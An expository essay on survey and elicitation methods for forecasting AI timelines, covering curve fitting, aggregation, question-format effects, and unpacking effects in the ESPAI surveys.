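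Rounding a probability distorts a timeline more where the cumulative curve is flatter. Suppose the vaccine researcher rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, so her answers are off by up to five. In years 7 to 10 of her timeline, the cumulative probability rises by seven points a year, so an error of five points moves a date by less than a year. In years 21 to 40 it rises by half a point a year, and the same error moves a date by ten years.

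Rounding also costs accuracy if the forecaster can really tell the finer values apart. A common way to score a forecast is to count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and then square the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If the true chance is p and she reports r, her average score is

p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for reporting r instead of p. Rounding 46% to 50% adds a penalty of 0.0016, and so does rounding 4% to 0%. For most purposes, rounding 4% to 0% is much worse, because it turns odds of 24 to 1 against into an impossibility. Someone deciding whether to insure against an early date needs to know whether its probability is 4% or zero.

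There is some evidence that people's finer answers at this end of the scale contain information. Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe an earlier study in which respondents who gave a probability between 0% and 1% then saw that range enlarged. They used 0% less often, and their more precise answers better predicted their attitudes and reported behavior. But the questions were about everyday risks, and a forecaster who distinguishes a 4% chance of AGI by some date from a 6% chance may not have comparable knowledge to support the distinction.

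### From three answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each ESPAI respondent's three answers about a milestone to get a full timeline, as Zhang and colleagues did in their survey. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three.

Suppose a respondent gives an event a 10% chance of happening by year 10, 50% by year 20 and 90% by year 100. The gamma curve that passes through her first two answers reaches 90% at about year 35 and almost 100% by year 100, so it nearly eliminates the 10% chance she gave to a wait of more than a century.

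Adamczewski found real cases like this when he reanalyzed the 2023 survey. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1, while the curve's were about 5,000 to 1.

The cause is the rule Grace and colleagues used to choose the best-fitting curve. They minimized the squared error, which is the sum of (p − q)² over the three points, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. A gap of ten percentage points therefore adds 0.01 to the error wherever it falls. A curve can't go above 100%, so overshooting a 90% answer adds at most 0.01, while missing the 50% answer can add up to 0.25. The curve with the smallest total error often matches the 50% point and one other but misses the third. In the worst fits that Adamczewski examined, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one.

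He recommends log loss instead, which for each point is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

This is smallest when q equals p, and it grows without limit as q approaches 100% while p stays below it. The respondent above, whose 90% became 99.98%, and an imaginary one whose 50% became 59.98% both have a squared error of about 0.01. But the log loss is 0.53 above its minimum for the first and only 0.02 above it for the second, about a 26-fold difference. A procedure that minimizes log loss will therefore allow moderate errors elsewhere to avoid one like the first.

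Adamczewski estimates that fitting by squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of responses. He also designed curves that pass exactly through all three points, but using them made little difference to the combined forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. The distortion matters much more to anyone who wants to know what a particular respondent believes.

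Even when a curve passes through every answer, its shape between them is a guess. The vaccine researcher answered 10% by year 5 and 50% by year 10. Her 12% spike in year 6 fits those answers, but so does an 8% chance in each year from 6 to 10, so nobody could infer the spike from the answers alone.

### From many curves to one

Grace and colleagues combined the respondents' curves by taking the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose five experts give a 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90% chance of a milestone by 2040. The mean is about 24%, because one confident expert pulls it up, and the median is 5%. For 2100, the same five give 20%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%. One doubtful expert pulls the mean down to about 77%, while the median is 95%. The median curve starts lower, ends higher and climbs more steeply in between. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone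 he plotted.

The difference is largest when experts fall into two camps. For FAOL, the automation of every occupation, many respondents' curves were near 0% in 2080 and 2100, and many others were near 100%. A mean of around 50% would match almost no one's view, while a median would fall in the larger camp and could jump to the other if a few people changed their minds.

Neither method makes full use of extreme answers. If one expert gives 10% and another lowers her forecast from 1% to 0.1%, their mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. The geometric mean of their odds, which some researchers recommend instead, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not apply it directly because many respondents' curves were at practically 0% or 100%, and a single such value can determine the result. When he capped the extremes, he found that the ordinary mean behaved roughly as if every forecast below 10%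 were 10% and every forecast above 90% were 90%.

He also combined the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL. The table shows the resulting dates beside the original ones.

| Milestone and method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL: gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together: exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

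Combining the two milestones accounts for most of the shift in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski analyzed them separately with his own methods, the 50% dates were very similar to the original ones. The choice between mean and median matters more for the other two columns. Using the mean helps explain why FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843 in the original analysis, since the mean can't get that high until many of the most doubtful respondents' curves have risen. The type of curve barely affected the dates.

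Adamczewski is moderately confident that combining the milestones is an improvement, but has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement. He chose the median partly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability.

Any single combined curve also hides whether the experts are individually unsure or disagree with one another. The mean is 50% if a hundred experts each give an event a 50% chance of happening by 2060, and also if half are certain it will happen by then and half are certain it won't. To show the difference, Adamczewski adds a band that contains the middle half of the individual forecasts. The band runs from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Earlier graphs of the survey had a much narrower band showing how precisely the researchers had estimated the mean,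 which a casual reader could mistake for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski notes that the wider band reflects differences in question wording as well as disagreement.

### What a perfect timeline leaves out

Suppose that none of this went wrong, and we had one forecaster's exact probability for every year. It would still be only part of what she believes. Suppose she holds the two-peaked belief about human-level AI described earlier, with these numbers:

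| Years from now | What she thinks would lead to AI then | Chance in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Current methods are enough | 4.8% | 48% |
| 11–50 | Current methods need one modest addition | 0.1% | 4% |
| 51–80 | Researchers have to find a new approach | 1.6% | 48% |

Her median is year 30, but she thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI will arrive that year, and only a 4% chance that it will arrive in the four decades around it. The median is also very unstable. If she moves four percentage points from the last row to the first, it falls to year 10, and if she moves four points the other way, it jumps to year 52. Someone who followed only her median would think she had changed her mind completely.

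The full distribution shows both peaks, but not the reasons for them. Her probability for each year t is a sum over the possible scenarios s:

p(t) = Σ P(s) × p(t | s)

Here P(s) is the chance of a scenario, and p(t | s) is the chance of AI arriving in year t if that scenario is true. Many combinations of scenarios give the same sum. Another forecaster could reach an identical timeline by expecting AI within ten years if governments leave the industry alone, and more than fifty years from now if they agree to a long ban.

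These two people should react differently to news. If, in year 2, the largest training run so far produces little improvement, she should become much less confident in the early peak, and he may hardly change his forecast. If governments sign a treaty, he should change his forecast a lot, though she may not need to. The only evidence we can update on using the timeline alone is that the event hasn't happened yet. If ten years pass without it and they learn nothing else, both should discard the first row and rescale the others, which moves both medians to year 64.

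A timeline also doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. Two vaccine researchers might each put the chance of success within ten years at 50%, but one knows of two similar projects, of which one succeeded in that time, while the other knows of 200, of which 100 did. If both hear of another success and recalculate the proportion, the first moves to 67% and the second to 50.2%. A ministry deciding whether to fund more research before committing itself would want to know which researcher it was listening to, because new information is much more likely to change the first one's answer.

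Finally, a distribution over the dates of one event does not show how that event is related to others. Suppose the health ministry's $30 million freezers will save it $100 million only if the vaccine arrives within ten years and the disease is widespread by then. The ministry gives each a 50% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%, and the expected saving of $25 million doesn't cover the cost. But a spreading disease may attract the funding that produces an early vaccine. The chance of both could then be 45% with the same timeline for the vaccine, and the freezers would be a good investment. Or an early vaccine may stop the disease from spreading, in which case the chance of both could be only 5%, again with the same timeline, and the freezers would be a waste of money.

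## Why do people give earlier dates when asked for a year than when asked for a probability?

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions produced dates for HLMI 17 years apart, although both elicit the same curve and should give the same date. By comparison, the combined date has never moved by more than 13 years from one round to the next.

### How ESPAI splits its respondents

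AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of the survey, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The respondents were researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person one format for all timing questions, to avoid confusing people.

About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question that year, so each format had several hundred respondents, and the two groups should have differed only by chance. The low response rate (15%) doesn't explain the gap either, because researchers decided whether to open the survey before they saw either format. But because nobody answered in both formats, ESPAI can show that two similar groups disagree, but not whether one person would contradict herself, or would change one of her answers if she noticed.

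### The effect from round to round

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, found that asking for a year rather than a probability affected the answers to all their prediction questions, as it had in pilot studies.

In a regression on the logarithm of each respondent's median for HLMI, the coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.34, which makes the median about 29% shorter, since e^−0.34 is 0.71. The standard error was 0.17, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a halving of the median. Where respondents studied as undergraduates mattered more than the format. Those with degrees from North America gave medians nearly three times as long as those with degrees from Asia.

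AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave later forecasts when questions gave fixed years and asked for probabilities, as AI experts did. The workers answered these questions during preparations for the 2016 round, and AI Impacts described the evidence at that stage as "modest".

The effect was stronger in a separate survey of machine learning researchers that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. They asked about a somewhat easier milestone, when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Timelines were 57% shorter when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years than when they were given years and asked for probabilities. A researcher who would say 40 years in the second format would therefore say about 17 in the first. In a regression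 that included personal characteristics and features of the survey, the format was the only significant predictor of a respondent's timeline.

Grace and colleagues report that the effect also appeared in ESPAI's 2022 round, but give no separate dates for it. In 2023, respondents' 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away when they were asked for a year and 34 years away when they were asked for a probability. The surveys don't show whether the effect is growing, because the 2016 estimate is imprecise and the 2019 survey used a different milestone.

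The December 2024 results don't show whether the gap persists, because Portfolio gives only the combined date for HLMI, 2042, which was 18 years away. If fixed years still produced dates twice as far away as fixed probabilities did, the two formats might have given about 25 and 13 years. But the combined date would be the same if both groups had said 18 years.

### The raw answers about HLMI

The dates above come from fitted curves, but the gap also appears in the raw answers. In the 2023 round, people asked for a number of years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. People asked for a probability gave median answers of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

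We can compare the two sets by drawing straight lines between the fixed-probabilities answers and reading off the probabilities at years 10, 20 and 40. The first two rows of the table show the result. Each of the other rows shows what the fixed-years group would have said if a particular explanation of the gap were correct, calculated from the fixed-probabilities answers.

| | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 40 |
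|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities, interpolated | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Fixed years, actual answers | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| *If answers are pulled towards 50%* | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| *If people divide 100% equally among the periods* | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| *If people give the chance for each period separately* | 23% | 27% | 27% |
| *If every date becomes twice as late* | 10% | 23% | 50% |
| *If 40% of the probability moves to "never"* | 14% | 30% | 46% |

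The comparison at year 20 is the most reliable because it needs no interpolation. Half of the fixed-probabilities group put their 50% date at year 20 or earlier, which implies a probability of at least 50% by then. The fixed-years group's median probability for year 20 was 30%. The figures for years 10 and 40 are less certain because we know only three points on the fixed-probabilities group's median curve, which are 10% at year 5, 50% at year 20 and 90% at year 50. At year 10, the curve could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

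### Explanations that don't fit

A pull towards 50% would affect only the fixed-years question, since only that question asks people to produce probabilities, but it can't explain the difference in answers by itself. The Bayesian sampler predicts such a pull, and the third row of the table shows its predictions with the same settings as before, five imagined cases and a correction of one. At year 40 it lowers the probability from 77% to 69%, which is the right direction. But at year 10 it raises the probability from 23% to 31%, while the actual answer was 10%. At year 20 it leaves the probability at 50%, while the actual answer was 30%, and a stronger pull towards 50% wouldn't change that prediction.

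The years in the question might also influence people. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 may take them as a hint about when the surveyors expect HLMI. If she treats the middle one as the surveyors' best guess, she should give about 50% by year 20, which is again too high. Or she may divide her probability equally among the four periods that the dates create, including the time after year 40. She would then give 25%, 50% and 75%, almost exactly what the fixed-probabilities group said, and the gap would disappear.

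The choice of years could also matter if people reserve a large share of their probability for the time after the last date, whatever that date is. The fixed-years group reserved 50% for the time after year 40. Surveyors could test this by giving a random half of respondents 10, 20 and 80 years instead. In ESPAI, the last date already varies between timing questions, but so does the event, so we can't separate their effects. According to Grace and colleagues, the HLMI question uses 40 years where other timing questions use 50 because of a mistake in an early round, which they kept so that results would stay comparable.

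Some people may misread the fixed-years question. It asks for the chance that HLMI exists within 20 years, but a hurried respondent might give the chance that it arrives between years 10 and 20. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 participants gave probabilities that fell over time for at least one question, which this mistake can cause. The researchers removed those answers, but they could not detect everyone who misread the question, because someone who gives 23%, 27% and 27% for the separate periods has answers that never fall. Such people would lower the results at years 20 and 40, but not at year 10, where both readings of the question are the same.

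### Narrow ranges

Another possible cause is people's tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, 1999), participants were far more overconfident when they gave ranges than when they judged how likely statements about similar facts were to be true.

A fixed-years question resembles the task of judging a statement, such as "HLMI will exist within 20 years". A fixed-probabilities question resembles the interval task, because the 10% and 90% dates are the ends of a range that should contain the true date 80% of the time. If people also make this range too narrow, the 10% date should be too late and the 90% date too early.

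The naive sampling model gives a rough idea of how large the gap should be. If someone imagines four cases, the earliest falls on average at the true 20% point and the latest at the true 80% point. Suppose the fixed-years answers reflect what people believe, and people asked for a 10% date name the earliest case they imagine. The fixed-years curve reaches 20% at about year 15, so they should say 15 years, but the actual answer was 5.

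Narrow ranges might therefore explain part of the difference at the late end, where the fixed-probabilities group reached 90% by year 50 while the fixed-years group had only reached 50% by year 40. But narrow ranges make the difference at the early end harder to explain and don't affect the median, so something else must be moving the whole curve.

### Two explanations that fit

The doubled dates in the table match the actual answers at years 10 and 40, and are seven points too low at year 20. So we need to explain why people who have to name a date would choose one about half as far away.

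Simple reluctance to name distant years doesn't explain why people give earlier dates when asked for a year. People may be reluctant because "eighty years" can sound like an admission that one has no idea, while 20 or 30 sounds like a forecast. But the format affected every prediction question in the 2016 survey, including those about milestones that respondents expected very soon. Grace and colleagues give medians of 3 years for beating the best human players at Angry Birds and 5.6 years for folding laundry, so few people had any need to name a distant year for those milestones.

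A broader version of this explanation, in which people anchor on today's date, works better. Someone asked to name a date may start from the present and move forward until she reaches one that seems acceptable. If she tends to stop too soon, all her dates will be too early, including the near ones. This could explain a gap that is roughly proportional to the distance from the present, but not why people should stop about halfway.

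The other explanation that fits is doubt about whether HLMI will ever arrive. In a fixed-years question, a skeptical researcher can express that doubt by lowering all three probabilities. The wording of a fixed-probabilities question implies that HLMI becomes 90% likely at some point, and she only has to say when. She may therefore answer as if HLMI were certain to arrive eventually. The last row of the table shows the answers we would expect if the fixed-probabilities group ignored a 40% chance of "never" that the fixed-years group included. They are all within four points of the actual answers.

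ESPAI respondents could write "never" or "infinity" instead of a number, and Grace and colleagues recorded those answers as 100 million years. But respondents had to think of this themselves, and the wording gave them little reason to. A separate question, before the dates, about the chance that HLMI never arrives would show how many people had ignored that possibility.

The dates that ESPAI uses can't distinguish between these two explanations, but also asking the fixed-years group for a probability by year 100 would. If people who name dates stop too soon, the fixed-years group should answer about 90%, because the fixed-probabilities group gave 90% by year 50. If the gap comes from ignored doubt, the fixed-years group should answer no more than 60%.

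### A survey in which the gap disappeared

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both formats to ask when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel things from its own point of view. They surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The fixed-years question asked for the probability that such a system already existed, that one would exist by 2034, and that one would exist by 2100.

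With fixed probabilities, the median researcher gave 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The public's medians were the same except for 90%, which was 2075. The table compares these answers with those from the fixed-years question, again using straight lines between the points.

| Group and format | By 2034 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, fixed years | 25% | 70% |
| Researchers, fixed probabilities | 18% | 90% |
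| Public, fixed years | 30% | 60% |
| Public, fixed probabilities | 18% | At least 90% |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the median dates (p = .88). With about 1,400 respondents, they would probably have noticed a gap as large as ESPAI's. In the raw answers, asking about fixed years did produce a flatter curve, with a higher probability in 2034 and a lower one in 2100.

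A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. With the same settings as before, the Bayesian sampler turns 18% into 27% and 90% into 79%, which is not far from the researchers' answers of 25% and 70%. This explanation therefore works reasonably well here, although it fails for HLMI. The result for 2034 is fragile, however, because it assumes that the fixed-probabilities curve is a straight line between 2030 and 2050. If the curve rises faster in its first few years, it could easily reach 25% by 2034.

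Doubt that AI will ever have subjective experience can explain the result for 2100 at least as well. Respondents in this survey could not choose "never" in the fixed-probabilities format, which Dreksler and colleagues say may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable. When asked for the probability that AI never has subjective experience, researchers gave 29% on average and the public gave 37%. In the fixed-years format, their average probabilities that AI would have it by 2100 were 61% and 58%. Adding the two answers gives 90% for researchers and 95% for the public, which leaves only 10% and 5% for dates after 2100. People who said that AI might not have subjective experience by 2100 mostly seem to have meant that it never would.

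The public's fixed-probabilities answers, which give the year by which an event reaches a set probability, are hard to reconcile with the chance they gave that it would never happen. The median chance of "never" was 25%. That leaves at most a 75% chance that the event ever happens, so there is no year by which it is 90% likely, yet the median answer for the 90% date was 2075.

If ignored doubt were the whole explanation, it should also have moved the median dates, but they hardly differed. None of the explanations accounts for both surveys by itself. The surveys differ in the event, the dates and the method of fitting curves, so we can't tell which difference removed the gap. Fixed-years questions do not always produce later medians, and a correction based on HLMI, such as halving or doubling the dates, could make forecasts of other events worse.

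### Which format should we trust more?

Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared the two methods directly in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*. Participants compared bets instead of typing in numbers. Each comparison was between a bet on an uncertain quantity and a bet on a probability wheel, a disc on which the size of a colored sector sets the chance of winning. The researchers either fixed the probability and looked for the matching value of the quantity, or fixed the value and looked for the matching probability.

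Fixing the value, which corresponds to fixing the years, worked slightly but consistently better. It produced more accurate and precise answers, and fewer of them broke the rule that cumulative probabilities can't fall. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

Together with the work on overconfidence, this is some reason to prefer fixed-years questions. It is a much weaker reason to believe that HLMI is 34 years away rather than 17, because slightly better accuracy on ordinary quantities is little help in choosing between two answers that differ by a factor of two. People also know roughly how large ordinary quantities can be, and someone can look up their values. Neither is true of the date of HLMI, and HLMI may never arrive.

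The finding about narrow ranges probably applies better to an event that nobody has seen. If people make their ranges too narrow because they can think of only a few cases, the problem should be at least as bad for such an event. The 90% date of 50 years is therefore more suspect than the 50% date of 20 years, because a range that is too narrow ends too early. The 10% date is as suspect as the 90% date, because such a range also starts too late.

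ESPAI's questions about narrower tasks offer a more relevant test. In 2023, respondents gave timelines for 39 tasks, such as fine-tuning a language model or installing the wiring in a new house. Each task received about 250 forecasts, or roughly 125 in each format. As each task becomes feasible, researchers can check which format's forecasts gave the actual date a higher probability.

But the 39 results won't be independent. If AI progresses faster than most people expected in 2023, many of the tasks will become feasible early, and the format that gave earlier dates will be more accurate on nearly all of them. That would show that the 2023 respondents underestimated AI progress, which could happen even if fixed-years questions reflected their beliefs better. To compare the formats themselves, we would need events from many fields, some of which came earlier than people expected and some later.

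One question format can also be "more accurate" than another in two senses: it can better reflect what respondents believe, or it can better predict the event. If researchers really expect HLMI in 2057 and it arrives in 2040, the fixed-probabilities question gave the better prediction because it misrepresented their beliefs. On the construction account, respondents may have had no belief about the date before they were asked, so neither format could reflect one.

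### What the average means

AI Impacts does not know which format is more reliable, and ESPAI's published dates give the two equal weight. In 2023 the combined estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 50% date was about 2040 when respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, and about 2057 when they were given a year and asked for a probability.

Although neither group gave 2047, it is a sensible compromise if one format is right and we have no idea which. It would then be wrong by seven or ten years, while choosing one of the formats risks an error of 17. But averaging helps only if the errors lie in opposite directions. If people give dates that are too late in both formats, the average will be too late as well.

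The equal weights also come from the survey's design rather than from evidence about the formats. If AI Impacts had added a third format that produced a date of 2070 and split respondents equally among the three, the combined date would have been later, even though nobody's beliefs about AI would have changed.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Grace and colleagues had many more respondents in 2023 than in 2022, which narrowed the confidence interval around their average curve. But that interval shows only how much the average might change if different researchers answered the same mixture of questions, not how much it would change if the mixture were different.

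The average is more useful for following changes over time. The 2022 and 2023 rounds both used both formats, so the format can't explain why the combined date moved 13 years earlier between them. Even the later of the two 2023 results, at 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Comparing different surveys is riskier. Müller and Bostrom asked only for the years at which human-level AI reached given probabilities, and their median 50% date was 2040. ESPAI's first combined date, from the 2016 round, was 2061. The difference may reflect the surveys' designs rather than growing pessimism about progress in the three years between them. Half of ESPAI's respondents answered in the format that gives later dates, and Grace and colleagues point out that their definition of HLMI was also more demanding.

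## How does the description of the event change its expected date?

A more demanding definition should produce a later date, because the event is harder to reach. But the date can also move when the same event is described differently. "The vaccine arrives after 2035" covers the same futures as "the vaccine arrives after 2035 because the trials fail, the regulator hesitates, or for some other reason", yet people often give the longer version a higher probability.

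To explain such cases, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In the theory's formula, P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), A and B are rival descriptions, and s is the support, or strength of evidence, that a person finds for each. Two descriptions of the same event can have different support, and so different probabilities.

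### Naming the obstacles

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 considers whether human-level AI will arrive by 2035 or later. Her support is 4 for "by 2035" and 6 for "later", so she gives "by 2035" a 40% chance. A surveyor then unpacks "later", which means replacing it with a list of specific ways it could happen: a shortage of chips, new laws, or a technical problem that nobody can solve. Each obstacle makes her think of evidence she had overlooked, and her support for the three is 3, 3 and 2. Her total support for "later" rises from 6 to 8, so the chance she gives "by 2035" falls to 4/12, or 33%.

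If she assumes a constant hazard rate from 2026, her median moves from about 2038 to about 2041, although she has learned nothing new about AI. The surveyor could equally have unpacked "by 2035" into three routes to early success, with supports of 2, 2 and 1.5. That would have raised her probability of "by 2035" to 48% and moved her median to an earlier date, within a year of 2035. Unpacking both sides gives 41%, close to her original estimate.

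Doctors show this effect when they make diagnoses. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half judged the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same conditions, now split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

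In another of their experiments, fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old farmer with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of only one of four outcomes. On average they gave a 14% chance that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave hospital but die within a year, 55% that he would live for one to ten years, and 69% that he would live for more than ten. Exactly one of these must happen, but the averages add up to 164%.

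Those answers imply two very different timelines. The 69% chance of living more than ten years puts the farmer's median date of death over a decade away. The other three answers put the chance of death at 40% within one year and 95% within ten. If we draw a straight line between those two points, the median falls in the third year.

A doctor might assume that nobody would ask about an outcome unless it were fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. The researchers also asked 149 medical students about the farmer. Half judged the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If asking about an outcome were enough to raise its judged probability, the total should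 have been well above 100%. Support theory predicts totals near 100% when there are only two possibilities.

Unpacking can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it listed four more serious conditions as well, 32% did. The effect also occurs outside medicine. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* reports that lawyers in its experiments gave higher probabilities to possibilities described in more detail.

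### When a longer description makes an event seem less likely

Adding examples to an event's description doesn't always raise the probability people give it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied the examples. Typical examples made no difference, and atypical ones lowered the probability. Death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease can seem less likely than death from disease. One explanation is that readers take the examples as a guide to the whole category, so they think about diseases like cirrhosis and forget heart attacks and cancer.

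The same could happen with the AI forecast. If the surveyor unpacks "later" into "because of a solar storm, a worldwide ban on computer chips or any other cause", the forecaster may think mainly about unlikely disasters. If her support for "later" falls from 6 to 4, she will give a 50% chance by 2035. The chance was 33% with the first list of obstacles, even though both lists cover every possible cause of delay.

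Unpacking an event into even ordinary examples can make it seem less likely. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that this often happened across six studies, especially when the details were already easy to bring to mind. They argue that a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. AI researchers already know the usual obstacles to progress, so listing them might have this effect rather than the one in the Stanford experiment.

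The probabilities people assign separately to all the possibilities can also total less than 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe conditions in which this happens in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. They attribute both totals that are too high and totals that are too low partly to differences in how much supporting evidence people gather. A surveyor who adds examples to a question therefore can't tell from theory alone whether the expected date will move earlier or later. She would have to give the question with the examples to one random group and without them to another.

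### Every task and every occupation

ESPAI describes the end point of automation in two ways. HLMI requires machines to outperform human workers at "every task". Full automation of labor (FAOL) requires that "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning machines could do each job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

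In the 2023 round of their survey, Grace and colleagues combined 1,714 forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and found a 50% chance of it by 2047. They combined 774 forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL) and found a 50% chance by 2116. Earlier rounds had a similar gap.

| ESPAI round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
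| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates are also in a surprising order, with HLMI before FAOL. If working as a surgeon is a task, or a collection of tasks, then machines that can do every task can also do a surgeon's job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. No respondent had to notice the conflict, because each person answered questions about only one milestone.

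The exact figure of 2116 is not very reliable. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, the last of which was 50 years away, so for them any date after 2073 depends on the shape of the fitted curve. But the gap also appears at nearer dates. The 10% dates were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, 4 and 14 years after the survey. The 50% dates were 24 and 93 years after it, so FAOL was between three and four times as distant as HLMI at both points. The difference between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions can't explain the gap, because ESPAI used both formats for both milestones.

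The two groups' questionnaires differed in more than the definitions, however. Before dating FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They also named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, followed by jobs in science and then healthcare. Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption".

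Naming one of the last jobs to be automated unpacks "not yet" by giving the respondent a specific obstacle to full automation just before she dates it. Adamczewski's reanalysis, which reproduced the original method before changing it, gave FAOL a 20% chance by 2051. HLMI's chance by then was slightly above 50%. In the Stanford experiment, naming three more diagnoses moved the odds on the remaining conditions from even to about 2.2 to 1. The same shift in odds would lower FAOL's probability in 2051 from 50% to 31%, more than half of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The comparison is rough, since naming an occupation may not affect researchers in the way that naming a disease affects doctors.

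If this is what happened, the later date could be the more considered one. Full automation requires machines to master every occupation, so a forecaster should think about the difficult ones. Suppose she considers four and gives each an 80% chance of being automatable by 2050. If the four are independent, the chance that all are automatable by then is 41%. Someone who pictures machines getting better in general might say 80%.

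Respondents asked about HLMI probably did not have the hardest tasks in mind. ESPAI respondents also dated individual tasks, and their combined 50% date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away. The combined date for HLMI, which covers every task, was 24 years away. These dates do not strictly contradict each other, because HLMI requires machines only to outperform human workers, who may never solve some of those problems. Different mixtures of people also answered the two questions. Still, the earlier date for HLMI suggests that "every task" did not prompt many respondents to look for exceptions.

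The extra instruction about disruption to science seems too weak to explain the gap by itself. Suppose the two milestones are the same, and that a major disruption would always prevent FAOL. To lower the probability of FAOL by 2051 from 50% or more to 20%, respondents would have to expect at least a 60% chance of such a disruption within 28 years. Some may have feared a war or a pandemic, but researchers in general were probably not so pessimistic, and most of them probably didn't notice that the instruction was missing.

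Respondents may have understood the two milestones as different events. "Task" can suggest something short and well specified, such as translating a page, while a manager's job includes deciding what needs doing. Grace and colleagues suggest that some people may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may have dated the adoption of AI, despite the instruction to date its feasibility. Respondents who read the questions in these ways would date FAOL later than HLMI, as the survey found, and part of the gap would then be a real forecast about robots, management or slow adoption by employers.

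Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right. A difference in meaning would explain the order of the dates, but it implies that machines able to do any task would still need about 70 more years to do every job. A mixture of narrow reading and attention to hard cases is more plausible than either alone. AI Impacts could separate the two effects by leaving out the occupation questions for half of the FAOL group and asking half of the HLMI group to name a task that machines will master last. If the gap narrowed, the preceding questions would account for part of it. Without that experiment, anyone who quotes 2047 as the date when researchers expect machines to outperform people should also quote 2116.

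### Living to an age and dying by it

A timing question can be about the chance that an event will have happened by a date or the chance that it won't have. The two must add up to 100%, so either one gives the cumulative distribution. ESPAI uses only the first kind of question. Life expectancy researchers have used both, asking some people about dying by a certain age and others about living to it.

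Payne and colleagues asked people to judge their chance of either living to a certain age or dying by it. Across three studies with 2,300 respondents, life expectancies were between 7.38 and 9.17 years longer with the live-to question, which they present as evidence that people construct their beliefs about longevity. Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, give the averages as 76 for the live-to question and 67 for the die-by question. Someone who plans to retire at 67 would expect to need nine years of savings based on the first average and none based on the second.

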